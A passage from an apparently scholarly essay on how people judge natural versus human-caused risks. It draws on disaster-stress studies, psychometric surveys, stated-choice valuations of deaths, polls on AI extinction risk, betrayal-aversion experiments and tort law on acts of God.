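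Each group may have had a point that the other missed. The residents of Vernon could reasonably object to how the state treated them even if the soil would never have harmed anyone. But a parent who marched against the dump and never tested the basement may have left the children exposed to a much greater danger at home, which was probably the one to remove first.

### After the flood and after the accident

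The evidence includes how disasters affect survivors, as well as how people behave beforehand. If human-caused disasters do more lasting damage to survivors than natural ones, governments have a reason to prevent them beyond the number of deaths.

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released little radiation, which made it a good case for studying such damage. A presidential commission concluded that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. However, a 1983 study by the psychologist Andrew Baum and his colleagues found signs of stress more than a year after the accident. They compared 38 people living near the plant with people near an undamaged nuclear plant, near a coal-fired plant, and in an area with no power plant. The Three Mile Island group reported more symptoms, did worse on tasks that required concentration,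 and had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine.

The combination of measures is valuable because people who want to make a case against a power company can exaggerate their symptoms but can't easily raise their hormone levels. But the groups were small, nobody had measured them before the accident, and the study didn't include victims of a natural disaster. In 1992, Baum and other colleagues compared flood victims with people who had discovered that they lived near a leaking toxic waste dump. Months later, the dump's neighbours showed more signs of chronic stress.

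Baum's explanation was that people don't expect to control the weather, but they do expect somebody to control a reactor or a waste dump. When those controls fail, people lose confidence in other things they had relied on. A simpler possibility is that contamination causes more stress because it lasts longer than a flood. Someone whose house has dried out can start repairing it, but someone who may have breathed in a carcinogen might wait decades to learn whether it did any harm. A natural poison that stayed in the ground might cause just as much stress.

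Larger reviews find a much smaller difference. In 2002 the psychologist Fran Norris and her colleagues reviewed studies of 160 samples of disaster victims, more than 60,000 people in all. They rated 34% of the samples from natural disasters as severely or very severely impaired, compared with 39% after technological disasters such as industrial accidents and 67% after mass violence such as terrorism. These are percentages of samples, not of people, and researchers may prefer to study the worst disasters. Still, if human causation by itself did great psychological damage, we would expect a gap of more than five percentage points between natural and technological disasters.

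The much higher figure for violence suggests that malice matters more than human causation, but this is uncertain because violent events may also expose survivors to more death and injury. In 2012, Carol North and her colleagues combined interviews with 811 people who had directly survived one of ten disasters. Post-traumatic stress disorder was more common after disasters that someone had caused on purpose. But intent no longer predicted the disorder once the researchers accounted for differences between the survivors, including injuries, what they had witnessed and earlier psychiatric illness.

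Natural disasters harm people's mental health even when nobody is to blame. A 2018 meta-analysis by Ben Beaglehole and colleagues, limited to studies with a comparison group, found that natural disasters nearly doubled the odds of psychiatric disorder (an odds ratio of 1.84) and raised psychological distress by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. It didn't include technological disasters, so it can't show which kind does more harm.

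The more convincing difference is in how communities fare afterwards. Neighbours often help one another after a flood. After contamination, residents may stop trusting officials and companies, and sometimes one another, a pattern the sociologist William Freudenburg called a *corrosive community*. Lawsuits over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska lasted until 2008, when the US Supreme Court reduced the punitive damages. Steven Picou and colleagues found that involvement in the litigation was itself a major source of stress in the fishing town of Cordova. Natural disasters can also cause this distrust if people believe officials neglected protections such as flood defences.

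Lasting distrust is a harm that a government should count along with deaths when it chooses between flood barriers and factory inspections. Distrust could also make the next emergency worse, because people who no longer believe officials may ignore a true warning. A company whose project kills a million people could leave billions of people who never trust such companies again. A project that killed everyone would not cause this further harm, because nobody would be left to feel betrayed, though a narrow escape from such a disaster could damage trust for decades.

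## What people say in surveys about natural, voluntary and imposed risks

In the 1970s a group of psychologists began asking people which risks they found acceptable. "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues, reports how 76 people rated 30 activities and technologies. The participants were members of the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. The list included skiing, smoking, vaccinations and nuclear power, but no natural hazards.

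### From ratings to dread and unfamiliarity

Researchers call this approach *psychometric* because it treats attitudes as quantities to measure. Some participants judged only the benefits of each activity, and others judged only the risk of dying from it. They put the 30 items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity that seemed twice as risky as the safest one got 20. Then everyone said whether each activity's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They could also say that it might acceptably be riskier. This gives

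acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ adjustment factor.

In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The participants who judged risks gave motor vehicles an average risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which makes the acceptable score 6.3 (50 divided by 7.9).

Finally, participants rated every activity on nine seven-point scales, such as how voluntary its risk is and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. Many of these ratings rise and fall together. In 2013, for example, the activities that people called involuntary were usually the ones they thought they couldn't control (a correlation of 0.80). Because the ratings overlap, factor analysis can replace the nine scores with a few combined ones that keep most of the information. Two were enough in both studies. One, *dread*,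 is high for risks that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening. The other, which we can call *unfamiliarity*, is high for risks that are new, delayed and poorly understood.

In 1978, ratings of how voluntary a risk was were linked almost entirely to unfamiliarity. By 2013 they were linked about equally to unfamiliarity and dread, so a high dread score partly reflected that people hadn't chosen the risk. Anyone who claims that the public objects to dread rather than to compulsion therefore has to explain which scales make up the dread score.

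The 1978 answers also cast doubt on Starr's assumption that society had already found a roughly acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer. As Starr had claimed, people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought beneficial, but this relationship was weak and disappeared when the survey was repeated. The share of "should be safer" judgments had also fallen to 26% by then. This drop doesn't prove that standards had changed, because the new sample was more varied than the League's members and many of the activities had become safer in the meantime.

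### Does choice matter apart from dread?

Starr thought voluntariness explained why people accepted some risks 1,000 times as great as others. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, replied that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also seem to influence acceptance. To separate these influences, we need to compare activities that differ in voluntariness but are equally dreaded and catastrophic. Fox-Glassman and Weber did this statistically for perceived risk. The table gives the change in an activity's perceived-risk score for each one-point increase on one scale, with the other eight held constant. An activity that was average on all nine scales scored about 35.

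| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Change in perceived risk per point | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | +10.2 | Yes |
| Immediate to delayed | +1.4 | No |
| Known to unknown by those exposed | −17.3 | Yes |
| Known to unknown by science | +1.8 | No |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | +14.7 | Yes |
| New to old | −14.4 | Yes |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | +2.3 | No |
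| Calmly accepted to dreaded | +3.1 | No |
| Rarely fatal to certainly fatal | +7.4 | No |

On these figures, voluntariness affects perceived risk even when dread and catastrophic potential stay the same. But the calculation estimates nine effects from only 30 activities, and several of the scales measure nearly the same thing. It also implies that, other things being equal, people find controllable activities riskier than uncontrollable ones, the opposite of what the idea of dread would lead us to expect. In 1978 the simple correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk was only 0.08. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of any of these effects.

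A risk can seem high and still be acceptable. Handguns had the highest perceived risk in 2013, with a score of 77, yet on average people wanted almost no change in their safety. Fox-Glassman and Weber tested acceptable risk only against the combined scores for dread and unfamiliarity, which together explained about a fifth of the variation. Unfamiliar risks were less acceptable, and dread had no clear effect. Since both scores include voluntariness, these results don't show whether it affects acceptance independently.

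The published averages allow a rough check of Starr's account. Acceptable risk averages about 26 for the ten activities that people rated most voluntary, which include skiing and smoking, and about 19 for the ten most involuntary, which include nuclear power and pesticides, so the ratio is 1.3. People who had judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer and nuclear power only two and a half times safer, which is very hard to reconcile with his account.

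The comparison is crude because it doesn't adjust for benefits, and people thought the involuntary activities were more beneficial. Average perceived risks also ran only from 17 to 77, so the ratings could hardly have produced a ratio near 1,000. The question also differed somewhat from Starr's, because the instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation. A skier might willingly take a risk on the slopes and still want the law to make ski resorts safer.

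### Natural hazards on the same questionnaire

Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic (1999), in *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards*, asked 68 people to rate five natural hazards and 28 technological ones on 30 characteristics and on the overall risk each posed to the health and productivity of natural environments. On average, people thought both kinds posed a moderate risk. They thought natural hazards did less damage to ecosystems, species and people than technological ones, brought fewer benefits, and were far less avoidable.

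The technological hazards did not score higher overall than the natural ones, even though respondents thought they did more damage. This suggests that a human cause does not make a danger seem greater. But respondents were judging how large each risk was, and someone can think two risks are equally large while thinking that only one of them ought to stop. Avoidability matters more to the judgment about what ought to stop. The survey also concerned damage to nature, and people might answer differently about human deaths.

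People seem to put technological disasters in a category of their own. Slovic and colleagues describe research in which Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar 18 risks were, including natural hazards and diseases. Their answers put the risks into five groups, which the researchers called hazards, accidents, violent acts, technological disasters and diseases. Homicide went with war and terrorism, although it has a very different profile on the nine usual rating scales. So people may notice intent to harm even if none of those scales measures it.

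### How people value deaths from different causes

People can rate two risks as equally bad without having to give anything up. In a *stated-choice* survey, they instead choose between programmes that would save different numbers of lives, and economists infer from the choices how much weight people give each kind of death. Suppose someone is indifferent between preventing 100 road deaths and 200 deaths from natural disasters, and also between preventing 100 road deaths and 100 deaths from terrorism. This person values preventing one terrorism death as much as preventing two disaster deaths.

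For "Valuing Risks of Death from Terrorism and Natural Disasters" (2009), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of policies. One series of choices compared terrorism deaths with road deaths, and the other compared natural-disaster deaths with road deaths. Respondents valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, and about as highly as preventing a road death. A government that followed these preferences would choose to prevent 60 deaths from terrorism over 100 from hurricanes and floods.

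Viscusi's explanations for this result involve more than whether people caused the risk. According to Vanderbilt Law School, where he teaches, he thought people dreaded terrorism and saw it as involuntary and outside their control. He also thought people had less sympathy for disaster victims because of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when insurance will cover the loss. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2006) had pointed out that people who build beachfront homes in hurricane zones face much more danger than those who live inland. Respondents may have given less weight to disaster deaths because they thought the victims had partly chosen the risk. If so, the result doesn't apply to an asteroid that could kill everybody, since there is nowhere safer to live.

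Respondents valued preventing road deaths about as much as preventing murders by terrorists, even though most drivers who kill someone didn't intend to. This is also evidence against a simple preference for stopping people who intend harm. Viscusi noted that road accidents pose a greater personal risk, so self-interest may have raised the value respondents gave to preventing them. In one version of his analysis, people who had been through a hurricane gave disaster deaths over a third more weight than other people did, perhaps because they found it easier to imagine themselves among the victims.

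Dread varies a great deal even among human-made dangers. When economists tried to separate dread from people's sense of how exposed they were, it accounted for 19% of the value of preventing a pedestrian's death and 98% of the value of preventing a death in a rail accident. Both kinds of accident have human causes, so human causation alone can't explain the difference.

These preferences could affect how governments spend money. American regulators use a *value per statistical life*, which adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $65 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, the value is $6.5 million. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, give $6.5 million as the average of the best estimates and suggest that the value might be twice as high for terrorism, because people dread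 it and don't choose the risk. They sensibly say only "possibly". A regulator who doubles the figure for terrorism can justify spending twice as much to save one person from a bomb as to save another from an accident at work.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Extinction would involve more deaths than any disaster in these surveys, but the number of deaths in a single accident may matter less than we expect. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found in 1995 that the scale of accidents had no effect on how people valued transport safety. Some analysts have proposed that an accident killing N people has an impact on society proportional to N^α. If α is greater than 1, one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any simple function of N would work, because they thought the impact also depends on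 what people learn from the accident about future trouble.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison on the public in "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019). They asked British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. They then asked whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe, or between the two catastrophes. Anyone who gave the second answer, as Parfit did, counted as finding extinction *uniquely bad*. Different groups saw different versions of the question.

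| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% |
| It leaves people unable to have children, but kills nobody | 47% |
| It kills people, and the question draws attention to long-term consequences | 50% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants would have a very long and far better future | 77% |

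With the plain wording, most people seem to have thought mainly about the deaths, much as an equivalence theorist would. More people saw a special loss in extinction when the question involved fewer human deaths or described what extinction would prevent. Treating any one row as the public's real opinion would be a mistake. Someone who has never thought about the far future may learn something relevant from being reminded of it, but describing that future as wonderful also changes what is at stake.

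The plain version gave no cause for the catastrophe, so its results can't show whether people think extinction would be worse if a company caused it than if an asteroid did.

"How Important Is the End of Humanity?" (2023), a later set of six studies by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and others, asked 2,541 people in the United States and China how high a priority society should give to preventing human extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. People thought society should spend much more on preventing it, but said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. This doesn't mean they would accept a 30% chance of extinction, since people can want urgent action on a problem without ranking it above all others.

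### Polls about artificial intelligence

Many polls about AI and extinction ask whether people have heard of the danger or how likely they think it is. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness, has asked people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts someone as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they say only "technology". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI in an early survey. The American figure later rose to 24%, by the Observatory's count, and then to 34%.

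People who see a list can choose a danger they had never heard of, as Rethink Priorities points out, and an open question avoids this problem. But an open question that allows only three answers may miss someone who worries about AI but worries more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. And a person who names AI may still want companies to build it.

Other polls come closer to measuring what people would permit. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy foundation, surveyed 3,128 adults in the United States. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. Seventy-two per cent favoured safety tests by independent experts. The question about rules combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only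 about stolen passwords could have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go ahead as fast as possible. "Proven safe" is an appealing condition, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and someone who would accept none might both choose it. To learn what risk people would accept, a poll would have to state the chance of catastrophe and the benefit, vary both, and ask about a natural hazard of the same size.

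### Small numbers and changing minds

Even that poll might not produce a stable figure. Respondents who have to answer in whole percentages can't say "one in a million", because the smallest answer above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times as large. Averages can also mislead. If nine people say there is no chance of extinction and the tenth says 50%, the mean is 5%, which nobody believes, and the median is zero, which doesn't reflect the tenth person's answer.

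The sample can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who had just attended a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 70%, assuming that AI development continued unimpeded, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. People who go to such an event aren't typical, so comparing their 70% with the 5% that ordinary Americans gave for extinction from all causes would tell us very little about how far argument changes minds.

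Many people may also have answered without much information. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of catastrophe and often put them at 10% or 20%. Online panic is a poor guide to what most people think, but it suggests that many people who answered earlier polls didn't know how worried some of the experts were. Knowing this might change their answers in either direction, since some would distrust the experts' numbers.

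People who know the numbers are still influenced by how a question presents them. In a choice experiment on public safety programmes, respondents showed a much stronger preference for saving lives when the description gave the number of deaths avoided than when it gave the equivalent reduction in risk. Respondents who were less comfortable with numbers were more affected by the wording. A company could say its project has a 99.9999% chance of killing nobody, while its opponents could say, just as accurately, that it would kill 8,000 people on average. Someone who accepts the project under one description and rejects it under the other hasn't yet decided what risk is acceptable, and a government that wants her opinion should show her both descriptions.

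## Experiments that hold the harm fixed and change the cause

Someone who finds a chemical plant more alarming than a flood may expect the plant to do more damage. Surveys that compare different hazards can't easily rule this out, but an experimenter can describe the same damage to everybody and change only its cause. If people believe the description and their answers still differ with the cause, the amount of damage doesn't explain the difference.

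### What people would pay

In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to prevent or repair threats to public health and the environment. The 16 issues were described as caused by either people or nature. Respondents offered significantly more when people were the cause, though the researchers say the effect was not large.

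Higher offers are hard to interpret. The average offers closely followed simple ratings of each threat's importance, so the researchers read them as expressions of attitude rather than estimates of economic value. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, give similar evidence from 37 public issues, including the effect of pollution on peregrine falcons. Ranking the issues by what people would pay gave much the same order as ranking them by importance (a correlation of 0.76).

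Suppose a respondent offers $20 to clean up a lake poisoned by a factory and $15 for one poisoned by algae. The extra $5 may only reflect greater anger at the factory. She may also think that pollution is easier to stop than algae. If she thinks the factory has wronged people, it is a little odd that she offers to pay more herself instead of demanding that the factory pay.

### Ten misfortunes with two causes each

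Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011), in *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, gave 185 people, mostly American students, an online questionnaire describing ten pairs of misfortunes. Both misfortunes in a pair had the same outcome, but one had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. Participants said which they would prefer, if either. In all ten pairs, significantly more people chose the natural one.

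| Misfortune | Natural and artificial cause | Preferred natural | No preference | Preferred artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sunburn | Day at the beach, tanning bed | 136 | 36 | 13 |
| Puncture wound | Dog bite, stabbing | 114 | 42 | 26 |
| Electrical burns | Lightning, power line | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Lung cancer | Genes, smoking | 81 | 60 | 44 |
| Deaths of 30 elderly people | Heat wave, carbon monoxide | 79 | 71 | 31 |
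| Temporary paralysis | Poisonous frog, nerve gas | 71 | 87 | 21 |

Fear doesn't explain the pattern. Lightning seemed scarier than the power line to 127 people and less scary to only 27, yet more people still chose lightning. Unfairness doesn't explain it either, since 174 people thought it more unfair to get lung cancer from one's genes than from smoking. A preference for the natural version remained after Rudski and colleagues adjusted for how scary, dangerous and bad each version seemed.

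A second group of 91 people rated outrage and responsibility. They felt more outrage at the artificial version in seven of the ten pairs, and in nine they thought it owed more to the choices of whoever caused the harm. But people's preferences don't closely fit the idea that they were avoiding wrongs as well as injuries. The natural version was preferred most often for the sunburn, though a tanning salon doesn't obviously wrong its customers and the second group felt no more outrage at the tanning bed than at the beach. Fewer people preferred the dog bite to the stabbing, even though a stabbing is much more clearly a wrong.

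In this experiment, people could also be responsible for a "natural" harm. Food poisoning came from an organic restaurant in the natural version and a fast-food restaurant in the artificial version, and people run both. The results are therefore better evidence that people like natural things than that they object to other people endangering them.

That liking for nature seems to hold even among people affected by natural disasters. Rozin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, surveyed 301 adults in five states where natural disasters are common. They measured belief in nature's goodness with 24 questions, scored from −3 to 3 with zero as neutral. The 120 people who said a natural disaster had affected them, a friend or a relative averaged 0.69, and the other 181 averaged 0.64, a difference that chance easily explains. The 59 who had personally been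 through a disaster averaged 0.70.

This was a survey, not an experiment, so it can't show that disasters leave the belief unchanged. People who lost their faith in nature after a hurricane may have moved to a safer state. Still, the sample is large enough that the affected group's true average is unlikely to be lower by more than about 0.1. The belief also goes with some factual errors. On average, participants thought 61% of the world's deaths have natural causes, while Rozin and colleagues put the figure at 92%.

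They also mention that participants in any experiment of this kind may not believe the harms are equal. In earlier research by Li and Chapman, most Americans did not believe researchers who told them that a natural and an artificial product were identical. Rudski's participants may likewise have suspected that the stab wound was worse than the dog bite, in which case the experiment didn't hold the harm fixed.

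### Dead birds and bad feelings

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments, one of which had participants read about an oil spill. In one description, the oil leaked from a platform, and in the other it seeped through cracks in the seabed rock (both are given in slides by Siegrist, 2018). Both spills killed more than 1,200 birds, but people judged the outcome more negatively when the oil came from the platform.

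Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute this to the *affect heuristic*, the habit of judging the risks and benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad. Someone who likes the sun may underrate the danger of sunbathing, and someone who dislikes oil companies may think worse of anything they do. In these experiments, feelings fully mediated the effect, meaning that the cause of the harm made no further difference to people's judgments once the researchers accounted for how they felt.

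Mediation shows how people reached a judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment was wrong. A person who believes that the platform's owners were careless will feel bad about the spill, and may have good reason to. Another finding makes these reactions harder to defend, because participants judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power even when given identical information about risk. Both are human technologies, so the difference can't come from a preference for natural causes over human ones. Participants seem to have interpreted the same facts differently because they already preferred solar power.

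### Paying people to be accurate

"How bad was it?" could refer to the harm alone or to the whole event, including the carelessness that caused it. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, asked more directly about the amount of harm. In their first experiment, 80 people (the figure comes from Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*) read about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the second group thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families, although the financial loss was the same.

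One could defend the second group, since being cheated by an employer may cause humiliation on top of the lost wages, and the families may really have been worse off. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* raises this possibility to explain why judges and attorneys also magnify intended harm, even though gruesome descriptions did not sway them. Their training may have taught them that victims of deliberate harm suffer in ways that accident victims don't.

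This defence works less well for estimates in money, because a wall costs the same to repair whether or not the driver who hit it meant to. Ames and Fiske found the same exaggeration when participants put a monetary figure on the harm, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

The desire to blame someone fully mediated the effect. In a follow-up paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, participants who had read about an intended harm chose to blame, condemn and punish over other appealing tasks more often than those who had read about an unintended one. Ames and Fiske suspect that people exaggerate the damage to build a case against the culprit.

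These experiments compare harm that an executive intended with harm that an executive caused by an honest mistake, so both harms have a human cause. A company that endangers the public for profit falls somewhere between the two, because its directors don't want anybody to die but know that somebody might.

### Betrayal aversion

In those experiments the harm had already happened, whereas Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, studied risks that people had yet to take. Their participants, 145 students in the Boston area, played for real money. Each decision maker could take $10 for certain or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. The gamble pays $10 on average when the chance of $15 is two in seven, or about 29%.

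Decision makers didn't know the actual chance of winning $15. Each wrote down the lowest chance at which they would take the gamble, and the researchers then revealed the real one. Anyone whose minimum was no higher than the real chance had to gamble, and everyone else got $10. Lying has no advantage under these rules, because you may miss a gamble you wanted if you overstate your minimum, or end up with one you didn't want if you understate it.

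Different people played three versions of the game.

| Who decides the outcome | Who else is paid | Decision makers | Average minimum chance of $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nobody | 25 | 37% |
| Chance | A second person, who has no choice to make | 29 | 32% |
| A second person | That same person | 31 | 54% |

In the last version, the second person could give both players $15, or take $22 and leave the decision maker with $8. The middle version offers both players the same amounts but leaves the result to chance, so comparing the two removes any effect of generosity or envy. The difference is 22 percentage points. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion, meaning that people feel worse about losing when they lose because someone let them down.

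We can estimate that cost from a formula in the later study of six countries. Let $15 be worth 1 to the decision maker, $8 be worth 0, and $10 be worth s. When chance decides, the lowest acceptable chance of winning is simply s. Now suppose that getting $8 through betrayal is worth −b. The lowest acceptable chance, m, then has to satisfy

m − (1 − m)b = s, so that m = (s + b) / (1 + b).

With s at 0.32 and m at 0.54, b is about 0.48. If we treat the averages as one person's answers, being betrayed felt about half as bad as losing instead of winning. For someone who values every dollar equally, that is like losing another $3.

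Decision makers accepted up to a 68% probability of the bad outcome when chance decided, and up to 46% when a person did. This reduction of about a third is large for an experiment, but far smaller than Starr's factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks.

In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues repeated the experiment in five more countries, bringing the total to 833 participants. On average, people demanded a 15 percentage point higher chance of winning when another person decided the outcome.

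| Country | Difference in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 25 | Yes |
| United States | 22 | Yes |
| Turkey | 16 | Yes |
| Switzerland | 11 | Only at the 10% level |
| China | 9 | No |
| Brazil | 8 | No |

The difference is in the same direction in every country, but the national samples were small. All the participants were students, so the results in the table may not apply to older or poorer people in these countries.

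The person who takes the $22 resembles the company's directors in that she profits from somebody else's loss without wanting to hurt anyone. But the decision maker could have kept $10 by refusing to depend on her. People who live under an extinction risk cannot opt out, so they may resent the company without ever having trusted it.

### Is it really betrayal?

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged other possible explanations for their results. Decision makers might dislike giving up control to a stranger, having to judge whether a stranger is honest, or owing their winnings to somebody's kindness.

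Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, propose a different explanation, *ambiguity*, which means uncertainty about the odds themselves. Many people would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones. Bohnet and colleagues had argued that this shouldn't matter in their game, because the minimum odds you would accept depend on what you want and not on how you expect others to act. Li and colleagues show in theory that it can matter, and they report an experiment in which the ambiguity specific to dealing with other people, rather than betrayal aversion, explained the results.

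A more direct challenge comes from *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, which reports two laboratory studies with 841 participants, several times as many as in the original experiment. The researchers made sure that participants thought they had the same chance of winning whether they trusted a stranger or entered a lottery. Neither study found any betrayal aversion, and participants were more willing to risk their money on the stranger than on the lottery. The proposed explanation is *principled trustfulness*, which Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) had already contrasted with betrayal aversion in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*. On this account, people feel uneasy about showing a stranger that they distrust him, so they trust him even when they expect to lose.

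Other results are mixed. In *Group identity and betrayal* (2022), betrayal aversion appeared in the first of two very similar experiments but not in the second, held seven months later. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* supports the effect with a different design. The experimenters kept the chance of betrayal the same and varied whether people could find out that a partner had betrayed them. The prospect of finding out substantially affected people's willingness to take the risk.

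It is too early to conclude that betrayal aversion doesn't exist, but anyone who cites the 22-point difference as a fact about human nature should also mention that no such difference appeared among 841 people.

### Bias or moral perception

One interpretation of these experiments is that they expose a bias. On this view, if 1,200 birds die in each case, the two spills are equally bad, and anyone who says otherwise has made a mistake. Another interpretation is that people are responding to a wrong as well as a harm. They judge the platform spill to be worse because its owners are to blame for it, whereas no one is to blame for oil leaking from the seabed.

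The first reading assumes that only outcomes count, which is what consequentialists and their opponents disagree about. The verdicts on the oil spill and the offers of money for damaged lakes can't settle which reading is right, because both readings predict them.

Ames and Fiske's results are different because the participants misjudged the amount of harm. No theory of rights implies that a loss costs more to repair because somebody intended it. Overestimating the loss for that reason is a bias, even if the culprit deserves all the blame he gets. Suppose a fire does £100,000 of damage, and a jury that knows it was arson puts the damage at £150,000. If the jury awards that sum and also punishes the arsonist for his malice, it has counted the malice twice.

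But the same results also suggest that people had noticed a wrong. They exaggerated the harm because they wanted to blame someone, and the executive who cut his employees' pay on purpose was more to blame than the one who blundered. So their mistake about the harm doesn't show that they were wrong to blame him.

People can judge harm and wrongdoing separately when asked about them separately. In 1998, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein showed 899 jury-eligible adults descriptions of companies whose products had injured someone. Kahneman and colleagues reported in a 1999 paper that the severity of the injury affected how much punishment people wanted, but not how outrageous they rated the company's behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that outrage is just a confused measure of damage.

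The tanning bed and nuclear power station cases count against the second reading, because it is hard to find any wrong in them for people to perceive. The experiment on finding out about betrayal also counts against it. If the sleeper in the Russian roulette case has a complaint, he has it whether or not he ever finds out. A person who minds betrayal much less when she won't hear about it seems to be avoiding an unpleasant feeling rather than the wrong itself.

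A third possibility is that these reactions are useful whether or not they are accurate. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* reports that groups with betrayal-averse members achieved more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them. People who refuse to deal with cheats may make cheating less profitable for everyone. A consequentialist could welcome betrayal aversion for this reason without believing that betrayal makes a loss worse.

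The experiments support both readings in part. People exaggerate harm when they want to blame someone, and many like nature for reasons that have little to do with anyone's rights. Neither fact undermines the judgment that a careless owner has done something wrong. A government that wants to respect that judgment without the exaggeration could ask one group of experts to estimate the damage without knowing its cause, and another to judge how the owner behaved.

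### From pay cuts to extinction

None of these experiments involves a risk of extinction. The worst outcome in Rudski's ten pairs was the death of 30 elderly people, and nobody in the trust games could end up more than $2 below the safe option. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that a political leader would rather face a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being killed by a subordinate. This is a guess based on games played for a few dollars, and people may well think differently when their lives are at risk.

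The exaggeration that Ames and Fiske found would also have to take another form, because an observer can't overstate the number of deaths when everyone dies, as she could overstate a pay cut. If she is angry with the company, she might overestimate the probability instead, treating a one-in-a-million chance as one in a thousand. She might then demand that the government deal with the company before the asteroid, while sincerely believing she was only comparing the odds.

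## How the law treats acts of God and abnormally dangerous activities

For more than 150 years, English and American judges have had to decide who should pay for floods, fires and explosions, often in cases where nature and people both contributed. Their decisions are a better record of considered judgment than answers to a questionnaire, because judges have to give reasons and a higher court can reject those reasons. However, judges also want rules that are predictable and easy to apply, which affects what they decide.

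### Harming and failing to rescue

The common law, the judge-made rules that the United States and many other countries inherited from England, requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. With some exceptions, it doesn't require them to rescue anyone. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing* (1898), the chief justice of New Hampshire imagined a man who sees a railway car approaching a two-year-old on the track. The man could save the child easily and safely but does nothing. The judge was willing to call him a moral monster but thought he would owe no damages.

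Judges can refuse to impose a duty to rescue without thinking it right to let people die. One practical reason is that if fifty people watch a child drown, a court can't easily decide which of them should pay. Parents do have to rescue their children, and anyone who creates a danger may have to help the people it threatens. France and Germany make it a crime not to help someone in danger when helping would be safe. But the basic maximum sentence for this in France is five years, compared with thirty for murder, so French legislators seem to distinguish between doing and allowing harm, even though they punish both.

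### Two mines and a reservoir

Two English disputes between coal mines come very close to a controlled comparison of natural and imposed hazards. In *Smith v Kenrick* (1849), the owner of an upper mine dug out all his coal without leaving a barrier, and he owed nothing when water seeped into the mine below. In *Baird v Williamson* (1863), the owner of an upper mine pumped up extra water to work his own coal, and he had to pay when some of it ran into the mine below, although he had not been careless.

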